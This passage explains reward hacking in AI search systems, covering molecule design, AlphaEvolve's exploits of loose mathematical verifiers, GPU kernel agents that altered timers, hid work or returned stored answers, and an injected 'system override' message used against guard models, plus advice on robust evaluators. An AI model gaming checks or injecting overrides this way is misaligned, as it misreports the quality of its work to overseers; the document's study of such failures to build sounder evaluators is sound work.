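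The method works only if the models make different mistakes. In Langevin and colleagues' tests, the disagreement between models trained on different halves of the data grew with the score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. The disagreement between models that differed only in their random seed did not grow with the score, so an ensemble of those models would have missed much of the error among the high-scoring molecules a search would look for. Training each model on different data helps, but gives each model less data to learn from.

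Subramanian and colleagues used an ensemble in nearly the opposite way. When choosing molecules for the next round of TD-DFT calculations, they favored those with promising predictions or high disagreement among the models. This makes sense when a more reliable calculation follows, because a wrong guess becomes a training example, but the same optimism would be dangerous when choosing the final molecule.

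### Staying close to known molecules

Yoshizawa and colleagues limited how far their search could move from the training data. They measured the similarity of two molecules as the number of structural features they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a new molecule shares 30 features with its nearest match in the training data, and the two have 60 distinct features in total, the similarity is 0.5.

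Each of the three prediction models has its own training data and its own minimum for how similar a molecule must be to that data. A molecule that falls below any of the minimums gets a reward of zero, however good its predicted properties are. The best minimums found were 0.66 for activity against EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for crossing membranes, so a molecule with a similarity of 0.5 to all three data sets would miss the first two and get no reward.

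With these limits, the search produced molecules that share a core structure with known EGFR drugs. In one test, the team removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, and the search rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. In another test, it rediscovered molecules that had done well in past experiments. These results are better evidence than a high predicted score because they rest on experiments the models had not seen.

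The limits must be neither too loose nor too strict, and no one can tell in advance whether any molecule will satisfy all of them. Yoshizawa and colleagues searched for good settings automatically, but each search took 40 complete rounds of molecular design. When they predicted 13 properties instead of three, most of the limits had to be low. Predictions can be wrong even for a close match, since a small change to a molecule sometimes alters its activity drastically. The limits also exclude any excellent drug that resembles nothing in the data.

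### Testing the winners for real

A final experiment catches errors that the simulator, the ensemble and the training data all share. It is slow and expensive, so a team can usually test only a few candidates. If each has an independent 50% chance of success, testing five gives a 97% chance that at least one works. But if all five are variations on the same exploit, they will probably all fail.

Teams therefore benefit from a search that returns varied candidates, as DiversePlace does for chip layouts. Subramanian and colleagues ran their search repeatedly and penalized molecules that resembled the best ones from earlier runs, partly so that the predictor would be reliable for at least some of the results. The bandgaps got somewhat worse as the list of molecules grew. Dalgaard and colleagues also found several distinct groups of good pulses and suggest that some may suit an experiment better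 than others.

Some laboratories can include the real system in training. In *AlphaFlow*, reinforcement learning controls an automated lab that runs multi-step chemistry in small fluid channels. The lab tests the agent's choices with real reactions, so the agent can't exploit a simulator's mistakes about which reactions work. A faulty sensor or a badly chosen measurement can still mislead it, and it gets far fewer attempts than an agent that practices in software.

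## Evaluators for search that writes whole programs

A search that writes whole programs can exploit the code that scores them as well as a simulator's predictions, because the programs often run alongside that code.

AlphaEvolve looks for better algorithms, as AlphaTensor and AlphaDev do, but it uses a language model to propose changes to a program instead of using their tree search. An evaluator runs and scores each changed program, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now regularly uses the system to help design its TPU chips. The system also cut the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes for each storage request by 20%.

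### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) requires the user to supply an initial program and an evaluator. The initial program can be very crude, but it needs markers around the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator is usually a Python function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers.

In each round, the system takes a parent program and a few others from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a piece of code to find and its replacement. The evaluator scores the edited program, and the database stores it. The database keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

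Evaluating one program can take around 100 hours of computing. This is practical for AlphaEvolve because it needs only thousands of proposals, whereas AlphaDev explored millions. To save time, the evaluator can start with small, easy tests and drop any program that does badly on them.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Most of the problems involved finding an object with some extreme property, such as a tight packing of shapes. For these, AlphaEvolve usually wrote a program that searched for the object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and the evaluator scored the best object found.

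One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates. This makes the search powerful, but also more likely to exploit flaws in the evaluator. The evolved program can call the scoring function repeatedly, so if the function overrates some unusual object, a single proposal may get millions of chances to find it.

### What a program can reach

AlphaDev could only append permitted instructions, none of which could affect the timer, whereas AlphaEvolve can write hundreds of lines in any programming language. Unless something prevents it, an ordinary program can open files, replace functions in memory or look up the expected answers. It can also produce numbers chosen to cause rounding errors in the scorer.

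NIST, the US standards agency, made the same point about AI agents in 2025: the ability to run code lets them pass a test in many new ways that its designers didn't intend. In one of its examples, testers at the research organization METR saw models modify the tests or the scoring code. In another, agents that had to fix a bug found information about later versions of the software in the project's history. NIST counts such cases as cheating because they defeat the evaluator's purpose, whatever the model understood about the task.

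A language model can also read the scoring code if the prompt includes it. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a classic puzzle about how far a stack of blocks can hang over the edge of a table. The scoring code allowed a small tolerance for rounding, and the evolved program placed the blocks exactly two tolerances inside the limit. That solution was valid, but a model that can fit its answer to a tolerance so precisely could also find a tolerance that lets an invalid answer pass. AlphaDev had no access to its scorer's code and could only have found such a flaw by trial and error.

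Letting a search agent rewrite code does no harm if its score doesn't depend on that code. In its search for matrix multiplication methods, AlphaEvolve started from a program that included a loss function, a formula for how far a method is from being correct. AlphaEvolve rewrote the formula, adding random noise and a term that favors whole and half numbers. The evaluator scored the finished method without using the formula. It rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so that it could check the method exactly, and counted the multiplications. The search produced the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices.

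### Loose verifiers in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in a problem's setup instead of solving the problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician and one of the paper's four authors, writes in *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) that the system was extremely good at this.

The team's first problem was about the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. An earlier proof showed that a certain ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator numerically estimated the areas needed to compute the ratio. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

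For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging the curve's height at 100 evenly spaced points. A curve with a very narrow spike of height 1 at each point and a height of 0 everywhere else has almost no area under it, but the estimate is 1. Using more points would lower the estimate for this curve, but a curve with a spike at every point in the larger set would still get an estimate of 1.

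For related problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant within each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The area under a step function is the sum of the heights times the width of an interval, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it from samples. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on four problems. Georgiev and colleagues say they would use the same setup if they returned to the earlier problem.

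#### Straight lines under a curve

Another flaw was in how an evaluator filled the gaps between data points. The problem was to find how few triangles a network can have when a given share of its pairs of points are connected. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and each gave one point on a plot of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to make as small as possible.

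The true minimum triangle density is a curve that bulges upward between certain edge densities, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. At an edge density of 1/2, a network can have no triangles, and at 2/3 the lowest possible triangle density is 0.222. A straight line between these two points gives 0.133 at an edge density of 0.6, where the true minimum is 0.142. AlphaEvolve chose its points so that the lines left out as much of the area under the curve as possible. The team noticed because AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the exact curve, which mathematicians already knew.

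The new score uses two proven facts. As the edge density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it rises by at most three times the increase in edge density. For the same two points, the first fact gives an upper limit of 0.222 at an edge density of 0.6, and the second gives 0.3. The evaluator uses the smaller of these limits, which is well above the true value, so AlphaEvolve can only improve its score by finding better networks. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

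#### Points that nearly coincide

Tao describes a search for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first verifier counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so their distances from any other corner were almost equal.

The revised score scales the polygon to a diameter of 1 and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Suppose four corners lie in a row, spaced ε apart, and a fifth lies about 1 unit away on the perpendicular through the middle of the row. The four distances from the fifth corner differ from their average by at most about ε²/2. For ε = 0.0001, that is 5 parts in a billion, which a loose verifier might accept. Dividing by ε² gives 0.5 however close together the corners are. Dividing by ε alone would give ε/2, or 0.00005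 here, so moving the corners closer together would still improve the score.

With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but it found none in which every corner has four.

#### Scores that can only err on the low side

In the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest shape that can go around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a series of positions, and the evaluator removed every part of the shape that hit a wall. If it had checked only the listed positions, the shape could have passed through a wall while moving from one position to the next. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts it could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time.

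The stricter score was only slightly lower than the estimate. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, AlphaEvolve found a shape with a proven volume of at least 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84. The team estimated the volumes of two earlier designs at 1.74 and 1.77, so the new shape's proven volume is larger than both estimates.

Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic for verifiers. Exact arithmetic stores one third as the fraction 1/3, so three thirds make exactly 1. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit for each number. If a quantity is between 0.333 and 0.334, three times it is between 0.999 and 1.002, so a verifier could not confirm that the result is at least 1. Both methods take longer than ordinary arithmetic, and a verifier that uses interval arithmetic sometimes rejects a valid answer. For one problem, the team compared a slower verifier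 that used fractions with a faster, less reliable one that used ordinary arithmetic.

An evaluator can safely accept a small numerical error if a proof shows that an exact solution exists nearby. AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The numerical error was tiny, and a mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby. The team also accepted some sets of points on a sphere if their error was below 10⁻⁸, but left the proof to future work, so those sets are only candidates. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets the same standard for AI-made discoveries in mathematics, which need either a proof that a computer can confirm or certification by an expert.

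#### Correct on every case tested

An exact verifier may still test too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt required a method that works on a grid of any size *n*, but the evaluator tested only sizes where *n* is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found a method that gives the best tiling for all of those sizes, including the 2,025×2,025 grid in the original question, but only sometimes for others. Every score was correct, so the program hadn't exploited an error in the scorer.

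A surprisingly good score can also be real. For a conjecture about polynomials, the team believed it knew the full range of possible values, but AlphaEvolve's results contradicted this. The team examined the polynomials and found that it had overlooked a condition in the problem. An evaluator that automatically rejected results better than the expected limit would have discarded this discovery.

Writing a good evaluator takes time, though accounts differ on how much. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to find the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues' figure is for a single problem, and they had worked with the system's developers. Many of their evaluators were also variations on earlier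 ones.

### When the evaluator includes a language model

In two side experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs query inexpensive language models during scoring. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could send simple questions to a model that had access to the function. The model's instructions prohibited revealing it, but some wordings led the model to repeat the formula. The best programs then became faster and faster at triggering this.

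The team fixed this by allowing only "yes" or "no" replies and treating anything else as "yes". A reply could no longer contain a formula, however the program worded its question. But the model still often gave the wrong answer.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle in which language models played three guards, some of whom may lie, and three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve's programs then told the guards that a system override had suspended their roles and that they had to answer truthfully, and the average reached $110.

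In its notes, AlphaEvolve's language model openly proposed this as a prompt injection, which is text that overrides another model's instructions. The winning program had a perfect score, but it would fail against guards who followed the puzzle's rules. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises users to calculate scores with fixed code, never with a language model.

### Faults in the scoring of GPU programs

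A kernel is a program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Faster kernels save money on every AI model that uses them, so several groups have used language models to write them. The evaluator compares a kernel's output with that of a trusted program and then times the kernel. The reward combines correctness and speed, as in AlphaDev, but here the agent writes general code.

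In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that it said had made kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users found that one celebrated kernel was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Such a flaw can arise if the evaluator calculates the right answer first and leaves it in memory, where a kernel that does no work can return it as its own output.

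CUDA-L1, a model that the company DeepReinforce trained to speed up GPU kernels, exploited the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, and the timer measured only the main one. Some kernels moved their work to other streams, so the timer stopped before they had finished. An evaluator can prevent this by waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the timer.

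*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, measured how often such faults occur. Its checks rejected 589 kernels, 14.5% of the agents' submissions, mostly for four kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the kernel does | Kernels | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculates with less precise numbers than required, then converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | Replaces the timing function with one that reports a shorter time | 134 | 3.3% |
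| Hidden streams | Moves work to a stream that the timer doesn't watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | Saves the output of the correctness check and returns it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The most common fault, and the most debatable, is using 16-bit numbers when the task requires 32-bit accuracy. GPUs calculate faster with 16-bit numbers, but these are less precise and store 0.1 as about 0.09998. Evaluators have to tolerate small differences because two correct programs may round differently, and the error from lower precision can fall within that tolerance. Some users would welcome the extra speed, so this is more defensible than altering the timer, but it still counts as gaming the reward here because the task required 32-bit accuracy and the evaluator didn't check for it.

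The 14.5% covers only the kernels that the checks caught, so the true share may be higher. Even a small share matters when a search keeps the best score. Suppose 3.3% of candidates alter the timer, and a false time always beats an accurate one. If the candidates are independent, 49% of searches that keep the best of 20 will select a false time, as will 97% of those that keep the best of 100.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) repaired an earlier benchmark by adding hidden tests and correcting the baseline to use TF32, a faster and less precise number format. Without the baseline correction, a kernel could appear to beat the baseline just by using TF32. After these repairs, 453 kernels from five models still seemed to be faster or to use less memory. Two language models from different companies then read each kernel's code and judged whether it did the required calculation.

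*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes similar checks used during training. The code first goes through an automatic analysis, and then a GPT-5 judge checks it against a list of known tricks. The judge can also label a trick "unknown" if it isn't on the list, which may catch some new tricks. However, a comment in the code could mislead a judge that reads it, much as the override message misled the guards.

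### Weights that make a violation profitable

Google sells access to AlphaEvolve and publishes advice for customers who write their own evaluators. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* begins with two risks that come from the scoring formula, even when the code has no bugs.

The first risk is that when a score adds up several sub-scores, AlphaEvolve may find one that is easy to raise and neglect the others. Suppose three sub-scores have equal weights, and a change raises the second by 10 but lowers the other two by 3 each. The total rises by 4. Google Cloud recommends lowering the weight of the dominant sub-score, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. With a weight of 0.5, the same change would lower the total by 1. But a change that raised the second sub-score by 20 and still lowered the others by 3 each would raise the total by 4 again. Capping the sub-score at a level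 that is good enough avoids this, because gains above the cap don't raise the total.

The second risk comes from the formula

Score − *w* × Penalty

where the penalty measures how badly a solution breaks a rule, and *w* is its weight. If *w* is too small, breaking the rule pays. Consider a program that plans deliveries. Its score is the number of orders delivered in a day, and its penalty is the number of crates loaded above the vans' legal limit.

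| Plan | Orders | Crates over the limit | Total, *w* = 1 | Total, *w* = 3 | Total, *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 112 | 6 | 106 | 94 | 76 |
| C | 105 | 1 | 104 | 102 | 99 |

With *w* = 1, the badly overloaded plan B wins. It beats plan A as long as 112 − 6*w* is more than 100, so any *w* above 2 stops it. A designer who saw plan B might therefore raise *w* to 3, and plan C would win instead. Plan C has only one extra crate, but that crate brings in five orders, so *w* has to be above 5. In general, *w* must exceed

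(illegal plan's score − best legal plan's score) / illegal plan's penalty

for every illegal plan the search could find. The plan that sets this limit is the one that gains most per unit of violation, which may not be the one that breaks the rule most.

The *w* needed also depends on how good the legal plans are. Early in the search, the best legal plan might deliver only 90 orders. Plan C would then beat it even with *w* = 6, and *w* would have to be above 15 to prevent this. If loads can exceed the limit by a fraction of a crate, any fixed *w* may be too small. If a plan gains five orders by going a tenth of a crate over the limit, *w* must be above 50, and for a hundredth of a crate, above 500.

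Google Cloud advises raising the weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid. The statement may change which programs the language model proposes, but not how the evaluator scores them. A more reliable method is to subtract a fixed amount for any violation. If no plan can deliver more than 150 orders, the evaluator can subtract 151 plus the number of extra crates from the score of every illegal plan. Every illegal plan then scores below zero, and every legal one scores zero or more. The penalty is still larger for a badly overloaded plan than for a slightly overloaded one. AlphaTensor's penalty for unfinished games works the same way.

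Partial credit for correctness needs similar care when the evaluator also rewards speed. The advice on evaluators is to give a program that passes four of five tests a score of 0.8, so that AlphaEvolve can build on it. If the evaluator multiplied this score by the program's speedup, a faulty program that ran three times as fast would score 2.4, while a correct one that ran twice as fast would score only 2. To avoid this, the evaluator can keep the partial credit but count speed only when a program passes every test. The faulty program then scores 0.8, and the correct one can score 3, with 1 for correctness and 2 for its speedup.

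### Code checks and what gets past them

The third risk on Google Cloud's list is a fault in the evaluator, such as a rounding error or test data that the program can read. The advice includes several general checks, but none covers everything.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the code for forbidden functions | Listed functions that reach files or other code | Other functions with the same effect |
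| Compare protected code with the original | Edits to code outside the marked blocks | Changes made in memory while the program runs |
| Run twice on the same input | Results that depend on luck | Stored answers, which are the same each time |
| Flag runs that take only microseconds | Many hard-coded answers | Hard-coded answers in a slower program |
| Hide the scoring code from the language model | Exploits planned by reading the code | Exploits found by trial and error |
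| Test the winner on held-out data | Answers that fit only the training data | Faults that affect both sets of data |

The results from GPU kernels show why one check is not enough. A comparison of the source files would have missed a kernel that replaced the timer in memory. Running a kernel on a new input would have exposed stored answers, which running it twice on the same input would not.

The check on running time suits some tasks better than others. A scheduling program that normally needs minutes has probably skipped the work if it finishes in microseconds. But AlphaDev's sorting routines are that fast, so the same rule would reject valid solutions.

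Hiding the scoring code gives limited protection against gaming. In the triangle experiment, the prompt asked for 100 lists of numbers without saying what problem they were for, but AlphaEvolve still found points that exploited the straight lines. A search can learn which candidates score well without being told why. The adversary that beat KataGo learned its attack the same way.

Fixed random seeds, which Google Cloud also recommends, make the evaluator give the same program the same score every time, so no program benefits from a lucky run. But every program is then tested on the same inputs, and a long search may overfit to them. Validation on held-out data is meant to catch this.

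Other measures prevent an exploit rather than detect it. Exact arithmetic leaves no rounding error to exploit, and allowing only step functions rules out spikes between sample points. The two proven facts about triangle density keep the score from falling below the true area, whatever points the search chooses. Each measure also blocks tricks nobody has thought of that depend on the fault it removes, but it doesn't help if the evaluator checks the wrong condition.

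Such measures are easier to apply when the goal is a mathematical object. The evaluator can save the object as plain numbers, shut down the program that found it, and check the numbers in a separate process. Then nothing the program did to the timer or the scorer's memory affects the result. Lean's external checkers are safer for the same reason.

A GPU kernel has to run while the evaluator measures it, so the two can be only partly separated. The evaluator can keep the timer and the expected answers in another process, wait for all streams to finish, and time the kernel on new inputs. It should also check the outputs from the timed runs, since a kernel may compute correctly only when it isn't being timed. These steps prevent a kernel from altering the timer, hiding work in other streams, or returning stored answers. To prevent it from gaining speed through lower precision, the evaluator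 needs a stricter accuracy test or a rule about number formats.

Held-out data also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the winning program fails on it, the designers will probably repair the evaluator, run the search again and test the new winner on the same data. After many rounds, they have selected a program partly for its score on those inputs, so they need new inputs to measure how good it is.
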